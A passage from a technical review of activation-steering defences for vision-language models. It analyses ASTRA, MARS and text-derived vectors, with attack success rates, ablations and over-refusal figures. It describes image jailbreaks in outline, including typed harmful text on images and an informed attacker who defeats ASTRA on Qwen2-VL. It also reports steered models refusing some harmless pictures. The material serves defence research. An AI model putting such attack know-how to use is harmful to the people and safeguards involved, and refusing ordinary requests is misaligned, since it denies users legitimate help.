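The push can also be very large. With α = 1, the activation (9, 7) would move to about (0.9, 7), far past the typical value of 8 for the first coordinate. Wang and colleagues use strengths of 5 to 15. At a strength of 7, which they use for Qwen2-VL, a cosine of 0.2 subtracts 1.4 times the activation's own length. This drives the activation strongly in the direction opposite to the harmful one, although they describe it as removing the harmful direction.

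The same arithmetic suggests why such a high strength can do little damage to harmless inputs. Two unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of around ±0.02. At a strength of 7, the push would then be about 14% of the activation's length, and the roughly half of harmless inputs with a negative cosine would not be pushed at all. Real activations are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

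ASTRA steers at one layer, the 14th in 7-billion-parameter models and the 20th in 13-billion-parameter ones, and only at the tokens the model generates. On Qwen2-VL, it raised the time per token from 27.4 to 28.0 milliseconds.

### Results on adversarial images

Wang and colleagues compare ASTRA with three defences that do not use steering (self-reminder, JailGuard and ECSO) and with two steering vectors derived from text. The "refusal pairs" vector follows the multiple-choice method of Panickssery and colleagues. The "jailbreak templates" vector, which follows Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), is the average difference in activations between harmful requests with a jailbreak text, such as a role-play instruction, and the same requests without it.

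The table gives the attack success rate in per cent. A classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, judged the answers.

| Model | Steering | Changes up to 16 | Up to 32 | Up to 64 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | none | 67.27 | 70.46 | 71.82 | 76.36 |
| Qwen2-VL | refusal pairs | 29.09 | 31.82 | 21.82 | 52.73 |
| Qwen2-VL | jailbreak templates | 68.18 | 68.18 | 65.45 | 74.55 |
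| Qwen2-VL | ASTRA | 6.06 | 5.00 | 18.18 | 15.45 |
| MiniGPT-4 | none | 44.55 | 47.27 | 49.09 | 53.64 |
| MiniGPT-4 | refusal pairs | 20.00 | 22.73 | 17.27 | 16.36 |
| MiniGPT-4 | jailbreak templates | 33.64 | 38.15 | 38.18 | 42.73 |
| MiniGPT-4 | ASTRA | 9.09 | 13.18 | 15.46 | 9.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 51.82 | 56.36 | 55.45 | 53.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | refusal pairs | 23.64 | 25.45 | 20.00 | 19.09 |
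| LLaVA-1.5 | jailbreak templates | 23.64 | 17.27 | 20.00 | 29.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ASTRA | 4.55 | 10.91 | 13.64 | 12.43 |

ASTRA has the lowest rate in every column. Its lead over refusal pairs ranges from 2 of the 110 requests (MiniGPT-4, changes up to 64) to 41 (Qwen2-VL, no limit). Wang and colleagues chose the steering strengths on separate validation images and requests, which makes these results more trustworthy than those for VTI and DMAS, whose papers mention no separate data. However, each ASTRA vector came from images with the same perturbation limit as the test images, which a real defender wouldn't know. In another test, vectors made with one limit mostly worked against images with other limits, but vectors from unlimited perturbations did not work well against small ones.

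A model can have a low attack success rate without refusing requests. In the printed examples, the steered Qwen2-VL apologises and declines to explain how to obtain illegal drugs. The steered LLaVA-1.5, asked for a plan to manipulate stock prices, describes a lizard on a branch. MiniGPT-4, asked to write a computer virus, answers that the image is not showing up. All three answers are harmless, but the last two no longer seem to respond to the request, as one might expect after such a large push. The answers to these attacks also became less fluent by one measure, perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. It rose from 3.7 to 8.6 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 6.8 to 8.9 for Qwen2-VL.

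Wang and colleagues ran a second test in which the models had to continue toxic sentences, and a classifier rated the continuations from 0 to 100% toxic. For Qwen2-VL and the smallest perturbation, ASTRA lowered the average score from 50.5% to 15.5%. Refusal pairs lowered it to 46.1%, and jailbreak templates raised it to 66.7%.

### Which parts of the method matter

An ablation on Qwen2-VL tests the choice of visual tokens and the centering separately. The "whole image" vector is the difference between the activations for an adversarial image and an empty one, computed without searching for influential tokens. The numbers are attack success rates in per cent.

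| Vector | Centering | Up to 16 | Up to 32 | Up to 64 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | yes | 64.55 | 67.27 | 69.09 | 76.36 |
| whole image | no | 60.91 | 44.55 | 63.64 | 75.45 |
| 15 tokens | no | 50.00 | 24.55 | 51.82 | 72.73 |
| whole image | yes | 46.82 | 47.28 | 42.73 | 22.73 |
| 15 tokens (ASTRA) | yes | 6.06 | 5.00 | 18.18 | 15.45 |

Removing either centering or the search for influential tokens greatly weakens the defence. For the smallest perturbation, the attack success rate rises from 6.06% to 50.00% without centering and to 46.82% without the search. Centering may help partly because steering switches off when the cosine is negative. If h₀ points away from v, nearly every uncentered cosine is negative and the model gets no steering. If the uncentered cosines are positive but smaller, they would call for a higher strength, but Wang and colleagues list strengths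 only for the complete method.

The random vector is a weak control. ASTRA's push is proportional to the cosine between v and the centered activation, which is close to zero for a random vector. The random vector therefore hardly disturbs the model, so the result can't show what a disturbance as large as ASTRA's would do. A large random disturbance can stop jailbreaks by itself. When Ball and colleagues subtracted a random vector at full strength from four text-only models, 29% to 43% of previously successful jailbreaks no longer worked. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that ASTRA's direction matters. They could shift MiniGPT-4's output either way by adding or subtracting the vector at a fixed strength at suitable middle or late layers.

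### Effects on ordinary tasks

ASTRA hardly changes the scores on ordinary questions about images. On MM-Vet, Qwen2-VL went from 49.13 to 48.66, LLaVA-1.5 from 32.62 to 30.55 and MiniGPT-4 from 19.40 to 20.62. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, no model's score changed by more than 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues used only 100 questions from MM-Vet and 200 from MMBench. Qwen2-VL's drop on MM-Vet is therefore equivalent to less than half a question, and LLaVA-1.5's to about two questions.

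Much of ASTRA's success comes from the gate. According to the supplement to *Steering Away from Harm* (2025), subtracting the same vector at a fixed strength also suppressed toxic answers well, but it lowered MM-Vet scores.

These benchmarks are close to the best case for ASTRA, because the typical activation h₀ comes from descriptions of ordinary photographs and most of the test questions are also about ordinary pictures. A harmless question that sounds dangerous would be more likely to trigger the gate. *SafeSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival steering defence, also reports more damage on MM-Vet itself. ASTRA lowered the scores there by varying amounts, and the paper calls the damage severe.

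### Other images and other attacks

Wang and colleagues tested how far one vector transfers by using the vector from the smallest perturbation, at the same strength, against several other attacks. It worked well on adversarial versions of 12 very different pictures, such as sketches, paintings and stripes, cutting the attack success rate on Qwen2-VL from about 64% to about 4%. The vector is therefore not tied to the kind of photograph it came from, although the same general attack method produced both sets of images.

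Jailbreaks whose images visibly show the harmful content are a harder test. MM-SafetyBench, which Parekh and colleagues also used, has three kinds of these images: a generated picture of the harmful subject, the harmful phrase typed on a blank image, and both together. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent on 80 requests, first without steering and then with ASTRA.

| Model | Picture | Typed text | Picture and typed text |
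|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 20.00 → 11.25 | 38.75 → 33.75 | 61.25 → 40.00 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.75 → 3.75 | 43.75 → 11.25 | 43.25 → 8.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.75 → 8.75 | 22.50 → 6.25 | 55.00 → 25.00 |

On Qwen2-VL, ASTRA is a weak defence against these attacks. With a picture and typed text, 32 of the 80 requests still succeed, compared with 49 without steering. With typed text alone, steering stops only four more. This is a serious practical limit because typing a request onto an image takes no technical skill, unlike making an adversarial image.

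The larger gains on the other two models are somewhat hard to interpret. In one example, given a picture of a city street with a phrase about evading taxes, the steered LLaVA-1.5 gives advice on walking safely through traffic. The steered MiniGPT-4, shown a phrase about hate speech, describes a photograph of protesters. Both answers avoid the harm by ignoring the phrase. If steering makes a model worse at connecting text in an image with the prompt, attacks of this type would fail, but so would many harmless requests to read something in an image. In the printed example for Qwen2-VL, however, the steered model repeats the phrase and then declines to help.

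### An attacker who knows the defence

In the tests so far, the attacker prepared the images for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows everything about the defence: the model's weights, the steering vector, h₀ and the strength. These are the success rates in per cent for the smallest perturbation:

| Model | No defence | ASTRA, uninformed attacker | ASTRA, informed attacker |
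|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 44.55 | 9.09 | 13.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.82 | 4.55 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.27 | 6.06 | 58.16 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ASTRA still protects the models robustly in most cases. This is fair for MiniGPT-4, but for Qwen2-VL the defence lowers the attack success rate by 61 points against an uninformed attacker and by only 9 against an informed one. Results are similar with larger perturbations, with success rates of 59% to 69% against the defended Qwen2-VL. The defence did better on the toxicity test, where the informed attacker reached a score of 24.6% on Qwen2-VL, about half the undefended 50.5%.

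An attacker with complete knowledge is a deliberately strict standard, and a company can keep its steering vector secret. The method and the weights of all three models are public, so perhaps the most realistic attacker knows how ASTRA works but does not have the exact vector. The experiments do not show how well ASTRA holds up against such an attacker.

### Are vectors from text too weak?

Based on their comparison, Wang and colleagues argue that steering methods from language models do not work as defences for vision-language models, because text jailbreaks and image jailbreaks get past the safeguards in different ways. They conclude that a defence should start from images. If they are right, this is a basic obstacle to using vectors from text.

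The comparison can't establish this, because the vectors came from different sources and Wang and colleagues probably also applied them differently. In the paper and its supplement, they describe only how they constructed the text vectors, without mentioning centering, a gate, a layer or a strength. Several details suggest that they used a fixed coefficient. Both original methods do: Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at every position after the prompt, and Ball and colleagues subtract theirs at every token with a multiplier of 1. Wang and colleagues describe both methods as using a fixed coefficient. They also object that the refusal vector raises refusals across all inputs, which a fixed coefficient does and a gate should prevent.

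The 6.06% for ASTRA on Qwen2-VL comes from an image vector with centering and a gate, while the 29.09% for refusal pairs most likely comes from a text vector with neither. In the ablation, the image vector with the gate but without centering reached 50.00%, which is worse than refusal pairs. It was also worse for changes up to 64 and for unlimited changes, and better only for changes up to 32. Taking the vector from images therefore does not by itself guarantee a better defence.

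Other results favour the image vector. In the toxicity test, even the uncentered version did better than refusal pairs at every perturbation size. With no limit on the perturbation, for example, toxicity was 10.5% against 40.5%. The image vector also suppressed toxic answers when Wang and colleagues applied it at a fixed strength, so it works without the gate. But raising a fixed strength can harm performance on ordinary tasks, and without the strengths and utility scores for the text vectors, we can't tell whether those vectors were ineffective or just applied too weakly.

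The claim that text and image jailbreaks work differently is based mainly on results for the template vector. In text-only models, Ball and colleagues found that such vectors work across very different jailbreaks. Subtracting a vector derived from one type of jailbreak left at most 14% of previously successful attacks working on average, even when the attacks included meaningless strings of characters. On Qwen2-VL with adversarial images, the template vector did not reduce the attack success rate, which was 68.18% with the vector and 67.27% without a defence. On LLaVA-1.5, however, it cut the rate from 51.82% to 23.64%, the same as refusal pairs, and it outperformed them for image changes of up to 32. The LLaVA-1.5 results would be unexpected if image and text jailbreaks had nothing in common.

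In the 2025 conference version, Wang and colleagues report that ASTRA also defends against a text-only attack, although its vector comes from images. They attribute ASTRA's success on unfamiliar attacks to a common harmful direction that appears however the attacker triggers the behaviour. If so, a good vector from text should find the same direction, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about different mechanisms. Both could be true if the template vector contains the common direction mixed with a lot of material about role-play and formatting, and this material dominates in Qwen2-VL.

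The refusal vector came from multiple-choice questions without images, yet it cut the attack success rate for the smallest perturbation by more than half in all three models. Unless these gains came from general disruption of the models, text vectors transfer to adversarial images to a considerable extent, and more than the paper's conclusion suggests.

Later papers have repeated the conclusion without testing it separately. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, attribute the weakness of the text vectors to a "lack of multimodal coupling". They use ASTRA's test design and quote ASTRA scores identical to the original ones, so they probably did not rerun the comparison independently. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, criticise ASTRA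 for relying on a single modality and build their own defence from both visual and text tokens. D'Incà and colleagues, by contrast, base their defence on refusal directions from text.

A fair test would apply both kinds of vector in both ways. The template vector could be used unchanged in ASTRA's formula, since it also points towards compliance. The refusal vector would need the opposite sign, so that the formula pushes the model towards refusal only when its centered activation points away from refusal. If the strengths were chosen to give equal MM-Vet scores, any remaining gap would be due to the source of the vector.

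## Vectors from a text-only language model that improve answers about images

A steering vector made from text alone can change the colour that a vision-language model reports for an image. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a "red" vector to its visual tokens at layer 20. The vector was a sparse-autoencoder feature of Gemma-2-9B, the text-only language model that PaliGemma2-10B combines with an image encoder.

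At low strengths, yellow-orange remained the most probable answer. The probability of orange peaked at a strength of 50, and red dominated above 75. In other tests, a blue vector moved the answer for a green image through teal to blue, and a red vector moved the answer for a purple image through pink to red.

The intermediate colours could appear because the model mixes colours like paint, or only because the vector raises the scores of related words. To see how the second could happen, suppose the image gives "yellow", "orange" and "red" scores of 5, 4 and 0, and each unit of steering adds 0, 2 and 3. One unit gives 5, 6 and 3, so "orange" wins. Five units give 5, 14 and 15, so "red" wins. Either way, Gan and colleagues added the vector only to the visual tokens, so later layers must have picked up a colour there from a direction that came from text.

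### Three ways to extract a vector

To improve answers about images, Gan and colleagues made vectors for four broad concepts: spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities. For each concept, they collected 20 sentences and marked one anchor word in each. The anchor word is "on" in the spatial-relations sentence "The cat is on the table" and "three" in the counting sentence "There are three apples in the basket".

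The simplest method, mean shift, runs the text-only model on these sentences and computes

m = (1/K) · Σ h(w_j) − (1/|S|) · Σ h(t)

Here h is the activation at a given layer, w_j is the anchor word of sentence j, K is the number of sentences, and S is a set of other tokens from the same sentences. In the example, the first average includes the activation for "on", and the second includes those for words such as "cat" and "table".

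The resulting vector points from other words towards words for spatial relations, not from incorrect answers to correct ones or from "left" to "right". It may partly represent grammar, since "on" and "under" are prepositions and most of the other words are not.

The second method trains a linear probe, a classifier that separates the anchor words from the other tokens. With only 20 anchor words and thousands of dimensions, many classifiers would fit perfectly, so Gan and colleagues first reduce the activations to 10 dimensions with principal component analysis. The steering vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, mapped back to the full space.

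The third method uses existing sparse autoencoders. It finds the features that respond most strongly to the anchor words, uses the language model o3-mini to check whether each feature's description fits the concept, and averages the ones that pass. At each layer, fewer than ten of the 16,000 or 32,000 features passed for each concept.

### Choosing the layer, strength and tokens

Gan and colleagues tested the vectors on CV-Bench, which Chen, Cai and colleagues also used for MAST. For each vector, they tried 16 layers and six strengths on 500 to 600 questions, then tested the best of the 96 combinations on 150 separate questions. The scores therefore avoid the tuning problem that affects VTI and DMAS. For spatial relations in PaliGemma2-3B, the best combination was layer 5 and strength 1.0. These were the earliest layer and the highest strength tried for mean shift, so a better setting may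 lie outside the range.

They added the vectors to the prompt's text tokens, the visual tokens or both, but never to the output token. The table gives accuracy in per cent for mean shift. Idefics3 is an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1.

| Task | Model | No steering | Text tokens | Visual tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
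| Spatial relations | PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Spatial relations | Idefics3 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Counting | PaliGemma2-3B | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Counting | PaliGemma2-10B | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 |
| Counting | Idefics3 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |

Most of the improvement on spatial relations comes from steering the words of the question. Steering only the visual tokens produced four more correct answers in PaliGemma2-3B, one fewer in PaliGemma2-10B and five more in Idefics3, a net gain of eight out of 450. (The paper's prose credits the 83.3% for PaliGemma2-3B to steering both kinds of token, but its table gives that figure for text tokens alone.)

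In PaliGemma2, visual and text tokens attend to each other, so a vector added to the question can affect the visual tokens in later layers. In Idefics3, each token receives information only from earlier ones, so steering the question doesn't change the visual tokens if the image comes first, as it usually does. In that case, the 6.7-point gain from steering text tokens in Idefics3 must come from how the model processes the question or what it retrieves from the image, not from a better representation of the image.

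### How strong the CV-Bench evidence is

With 150 questions, a gain of 7.3 points is 11 more correct answers. The unsteered score has a standard error of √(0.76 · 0.24 / 150), or 3.5 points, and the steered score has one of 3.0 points. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.0²) = 4.6 points. The gain would then be 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

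The steered and unsteered models answered the same questions, so their scores are not independent, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If steering corrected 11 answers and made none wrong, the gain would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If it corrected 30 and made 19 wrong, the standard error would again be 4.6 points. Gan and colleagues do not report these counts for CV-Bench.

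The agreement between models is more convincing than any single score. When text tokens were steered, the three models together gave 27 more correct answers out of 450 on spatial relations, and no model got worse. Counting improved by at most four answers per model with mean shift and five with the autoencoder features, too few to distinguish from chance. The version that Gan and colleagues published in July 2026 has the same headline figures for CV-Bench.

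### Results on five other datasets

Gan and colleagues then reused the layers and strengths from CV-Bench on five other datasets. They chose only which tokens to steer, using 25 or 50 validation questions. The two What'sUp sets contain photographs of two household objects in simple arrangements. The BLINK questions ask which of two boxes fits an object better. CLEVR and Super-CLEVR test counting. The table again gives accuracy without steering and with mean shift steering.

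| Dataset | PaliGemma2-3B | PaliGemma2-10B | Idefics3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | 62.7 → 75.4 | 68.5 → 74.9 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| What'sUp-B | 60.6 → 60.3 | 81.8 → 82.1 | 52.0 → 63.4 |
| BLINK | 41.2 → 44.3 | 51.6 → 57.7 | 53.6 → 55.7 |
| CLEVR | 52.4 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 80.4 | 59.8 → 94.0 |
| Super-CLEVR | 26.9 → 33.1 | 40.0 → 44.6 | 66.5 → 68.5 |

The average gain was 7.6 points for mean shift, 6.0 for autoencoder features and 3.9 for probes, compared with 1.0 for prompting. But the ranking varies. On What'sUp-A, the probe did best for PaliGemma2-3B, gaining 15.8 points, and the autoencoder features did best for PaliGemma2-10B, gaining 11.6.

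CLEVR accounts for more than half of the average gain from mean shift. Without it, the average gain is about 4.5 points. The largest gain, Idefics3's rise from 59.8% to 94.0%, is about 154 more correct answers out of 450, too many to be due to chance.

It's less clear that the vector made Idefics3 better at seeing how many objects there are. Without steering, the model did worse on CLEVR than on Super-CLEVR, although Super-CLEVR was much harder for both PaliGemma2 models. A model that reaches 94% after a fixed vector is added could probably count the shapes all along. Steering may have helped it use that ability or answer in the required form. The prompt asks for a bare number, and the vector comes from number words. An analysis of the unsteered model's errors could distinguish these explanations, but Gan and colleagues do not provide one.

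Gan and colleagues also report no test with a random vector of the same size. The closest test they report uses the vector for one concept on another task. In PaliGemma2-3B, the attribute vector, which comes from words such as "red" and "beautiful", also improved answers about spatial relations, and the entity vector improved them less. They suggest that these vectors help the model identify the objects in the question. The result could also mean that the improvement depends little on which concept the vector represents.

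The paper reports significance tests only for What'sUp-A and CLEVR, where steering helped most. Five of the six mean-shift results there are significant. The evidence that steering has a real effect is therefore good on some datasets, but the evidence about why is much weaker. Chen, Cai and colleagues used a different model and different vectors, and found that fixed steering hardly changed accuracy on CV-Bench.

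None of the tests measures object hallucination or refusal. A question about whether the cup is left or right of the bowl implies that both are in the picture, so a model could improve on such questions and still report objects that aren't there.

### Do text and images share directions?

Gan and colleagues see their results as evidence that text and images share representations. Most of the gain on spatial relations came from text tokens, so the results are stronger evidence that directions from the text-only model still work after it is trained on images. Results from other experiments conflict on whether those directions have the same meaning in visual tokens.

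Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, tried to make LLaVA-NeXT describe one kind of object as another by steering its visual tokens. Vectors from images worked: when they steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. Vectors from the objects' names did no better than random ones, whether taken from the model's activations or from the vectors it uses to score output words.

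Rajaram and colleagues think this is because visual tokens resemble text only in later layers, after the model has stopped using them. Erasing all visual tokens after layer 12 hardly affected the descriptions. However, they measured only whether the descriptions were coherent, not whether they were accurate.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for late alignment in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They connected an image encoder to Gemma-2-2B, the language model inside PaliGemma2-3B, without changing the weights of either. Sparse autoencoders made for text described the visual tokens well only from around layer 18 of 26.

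Wybitul, Rando and colleagues dispute this in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026). They took the activation for a word in Gemma 3 4B and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its activations pointed the same way. Even when they used layer 1 activations, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the resulting animals when told the picture showed an animal. *LatentLens* (2026) also reports alignment in early layers.

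Centering may explain part of the disagreement. Wybitul and colleagues subtract a typical text activation from the text and a typical image activation from the image, whereas Venhoff and colleagues apply the autoencoders to uncentered activations. Visual tokens could lie far from text tokens overall and still vary along similar directions. Steering with text vectors could then work, because it only requires shared directions.

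Results on newer models support this possibility. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu et al., 2026) extracted emotion vectors from written stories and added them to the visual tokens while the models processed images of faces. In Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, these vectors changed the reported emotion about as much as vectors from images did, even though the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31. However, the vectors came from the vision-language models themselves rather than a text-only model, and changing the emotion a model reports does not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

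### Why spatial relations are a special case

Gan and colleagues saw their clearest gains on CV-Bench in spatial relations, but left and right transferred poorly in another study. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested eight concepts in three models that generate both text and images. For seven of the concepts, including emotion, age and colour, text vectors had more than 80% of the effect of image vectors on generated images at some range of layers. The eighth, left and right, failed in most settings.

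The two results are compatible, because the vector that Gan and colleagues used does not distinguish left from right. A vector that always favoured "left" would help when the answer is "left" and hurt when it is "right". Their vector must have improved accuracy in a way that helps with both answers, such as by strengthening the emphasis on the relation in the question. Such an emphasis would also fit the larger gains from steering text tokens.

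To strengthen the distinction between left and right itself, the push has to depend on the image. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, change the output h of selected attention heads to

h′ = h + α · ((h − μ) · v) · v

where μ is the head's average output and v is a direction, taken from examples with images, that separates two opposite answers. If the activation already leans towards "left", this pushes it further left, and if it leans towards "right", it goes further right. Steering at most 1% of the language model's heads raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points in InternVL3.5, 6.5 in Ministral 3 and 7.9 in Gemma 3, without harming general performance.

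Stöhr and colleagues did not test vectors from text, so their study doesn't show which source is better. They warn that choosing heads with a probe can improve scores by strengthening language habits instead of the use of the image. To guard against this, they pair each picture with one in which the objects have swapped places. Spatial steering can also fail. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), steering Qwen2.5-VL on spatial tasks in computer interfaces produced a gain of 1.5 points, which was not significant, though this vector was not from a text-only model either.

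### Which models the method suits

Gan and colleagues' method needs a vision-language model whose text-only predecessor is available, because the vector must match the activation space of the model that receives it. Models trained on text and images from the start have no such predecessor. Researchers can still extract vectors from these models by giving them text alone, as Zeng and colleagues did, but existing tools for text-only models don't help.

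*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that vectors from language models could steer image models trained without text, after a rotation was fitted between the two spaces. Gan and colleagues needed no rotation for PaliGemma2 and Idefics3, because the language model in each starts with the coordinates of its text-only predecessor. Longer training on images could move a model further from those coordinates and make the predecessor's vectors less useful. The three models Gan and colleagues tested take in the image only at the start of the language model. Designs such as Qwen3-VL add image features at several layers, and it is unknown how well vectors from a text-only predecessor would work in them.

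## Refusal directions from text applied to images and video

A text-derived vector that helps a model count objects may not help it refuse harmful images. In June 2026, D'Incà and colleagues tested whether a text-derived vector could produce refusals, using a method they call Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). They computed a refusal direction from the activations of vision-language models given only text, then used it to steer the same models on images and videos, so the setup requires no harmful images.

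### Steering with a direction from 200 prompts

The prompts came from two existing collections, 100 harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. D'Incà and colleagues kept the harmful prompts that the model refused and the ordinary ones that it answered. From these they computed a refusal direction d of length 1 at every layer. They first tried a simple formula:

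h′ = h + α(h·d)d

The product h·d measures how far the activation already lies along the refusal direction. Steering with this formula strengthens the model's existing tendency, pushing the activation further towards refusal if the product is positive and further towards acceptance if it is negative.

D'Incà and colleagues tested the model on images from ViSU, a collection of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. They asked it to caption each picture and counted a refusal as correct for the unsafe ones. The request is always harmless and only the picture differs, so the test isolates the picture's effect on refusal. However, some users, such as content moderators, would want a description of a violent picture.

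With a steering strength of α = 1, steering at most layers made Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 refuse more of the unsafe pictures than of the safe ones, so a direction from text carries over to images. At some layers, however, the models also refused many safe pictures, up to 96.4% of them at layer 10 of Gemma 3. Raising the strength increased refusals of both safe and unsafe pictures in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, while Gemma 3 already did worse on unsafe pictures at α = 2.

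### Why models refuse harmless pictures

This happens because activations for pictures tend to lie along the refusal direction whatever the pictures show. Suppose d = (1, 0), and an unsafe picture produces the activation (5, 1) and a safe one (4, 1). Their projections on d are 5 and 4. With α = 1, the formula moves them to (10, 1) and (8, 1), so both get a large push towards refusal, mostly because of the component along d that they share.

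Like ASTRA, MARS subtracts this common part, but estimates it from randomly coloured images without content instead of from photographs. If this neutral mean is (4.5, 0), the centered activations are (0.5, 1) for the unsafe picture and (−0.5, 1) for the safe one. Their projections onto the refusal direction are 0.5 and −0.5, so only the unsafe picture's activation points towards refusal.

Centering shifts the zero point of the projections, which matters because the sign of a projection determines the direction of the push. The projections still differ by 1, so centering adds no information about which picture is unsafe.

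D'Incà and colleagues also report a separation score, the average cosine between d and the activations for unsafe pictures minus the average for safe ones. Centering raised this score across layers and models. In the example, it would raise the score from 0.01 to 0.89 even though the two activations stay exactly as far apart. This is because the cosine divides by an activation's length, and subtracting a large common part leaves much shorter vectors. Some of the improvement therefore comes only from the shorter vectors, so the refusal rates are better evidence.

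### When, how far and where MARS steers

MARS computes the centered activation h_c at one layer and steers only if h_c·d is positive. The length of the push is the distance from h_c to the nearer of two points, the mean activation on accepted text prompts and the mean on refused ones:

r = min(‖h_c − μ_accepted‖, ‖h_c − μ_refused‖)

h′ = h + r·d

The projection determines whether MARS steers, but not how strongly. The paper writes the push as a strength times the projection, but the formula for the strength divides by the size of the projection, which cancels it. A picture with a projection of 0.01 therefore gets the same full push as one that is clearly dangerous.

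This choice of r is meant to keep the steered activation in a region that the text examples cover, but it limits the push only loosely. Suppose the mean for refused prompts is (2, 1) and is the nearer of the two means. The unsafe picture at (0.5, 1) is then 1.5 away and lands exactly on that mean. If the mean is instead (2, −1), the distance is 2.5 and the picture lands at (3, 1), which is past the mean in the first coordinate and no closer to it in the second. Activations for pictures probably differ from those for text in many ways unrelated to refusal, so steering may often push them too far.

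To choose the layer, D'Incà and colleagues use a second set of text prompts, again 100 harmful and 100 harmless. They add up three scores for each layer:

- the similarity between d and a refusal direction computed from the second set
- the share of prompts in the second set that lie closer to the correct mean
- how far the harmless prompts lie on the accepted side of the midpoint between the means.

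This selects layer 26 in Gemma 3, 25 in InternVL3.5, 23 in Qwen3-VL, and 22 in both Molmo2 and Qwen3.5. MARS steers every prompt token at that layer but only the first answer token, because the opening largely determines the rest of the answer.

### Results on images and videos

The table gives refusal rates in per cent, first without steering and then with MARS. Lower is better for the safe pictures, and higher is better in the other columns.

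| Model | ViSU, safe pictures | ViSU, unsafe pictures | HADES | Unsafe videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 17.9 → 59.2 | – |
| Molmo2 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 17.2 → 95.8 | 28.8 → 69.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 16.7 → 88.3 | 4.7 → 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 62.0 → 98.3 | 28.8 → 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 65.3 → 99.5 | 26.2 → 78.2 |

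Every model refuses far more unsafe pictures with MARS. Over-refusal ranges from 0.6% of safe pictures in Qwen3.5 to 10.3% in InternVL3.5, and the InternVL3.5 rate would be too high for a general assistant.

HADES is a set of image jailbreaks that combine harmful pictures with written cues. D'Incà and colleagues replaced its openly harmful requests with a neutral one that asks how to perform the activity in the image. This change alone lowered Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 94.7% to 62.0% and Molmo2's from 89.4% to 17.2%. With MARS, every model except Gemma 3 refused the neutral request more often than it had refused the original requests without MARS. Gemma 3 had refused 85.7% of the original requests.

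Refusal phrases don't guarantee a safe answer. In InternVL3.5, 88.3% of the steered answers to HADES contain such a phrase, but the safety classifier Llama Guard rates only 79.8% of all answers as safe. So at least 8.5% of the answers contain a refusal phrase but are rated unsafe. Either the model apologised and then complied, or the classifier made mistakes.

The video test, Video-SafetyBench, pairs harmful videos with requests that sound harmless. In one example, the video shows a bird in distress and the user asks how to achieve the bird's condition. The unsteered Molmo2 explains how to wrap wire around the bird, while the steered model declines and suggests a vet. Steering makes three of the four models answer far fewer of these requests, although the direction comes from text alone. The fourth, InternVL3.5, still answers 88% of them. D'Incà and colleagues report no refusal rates for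 harmless videos, so it is unknown how often the steered models over-refuse on video.

Two other defences help to separate the effect of a direction's source from the effect of how a method applies it. AdaSteer, a steering method designed for text-only models, raised the refusal of unsafe ViSU pictures by at most 4.4 points in any model, so a text-derived vector alone is not enough. Image data doesn't guarantee a better defence either. SASA trains a classifier on activations from harmful images and jailbreaks. It made Gemma 3 refuse 90.0% of the unsafe pictures but also 71.1% of the safe ones, and with it Qwen3-VL refused only 20.1% of the unsafe ones. The most informative comparison would use a refusal direction from images in the same formula as MARS, but it is missing. The results therefore show that text is enough for large gains, but not what is lost by leaving out images.

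### What centering contributes, and a cost on Qwen3.5

D'Incà and colleagues also ran MARS without centering. These are the refusal rates on ViSU in per cent:

| Model | Safe, centered | Safe, not centered | Unsafe, centered | Unsafe, not centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 43.3 | 26.4 |
| Molmo2 | 7.3 | 99.2 | 68.1 | 97.1 |
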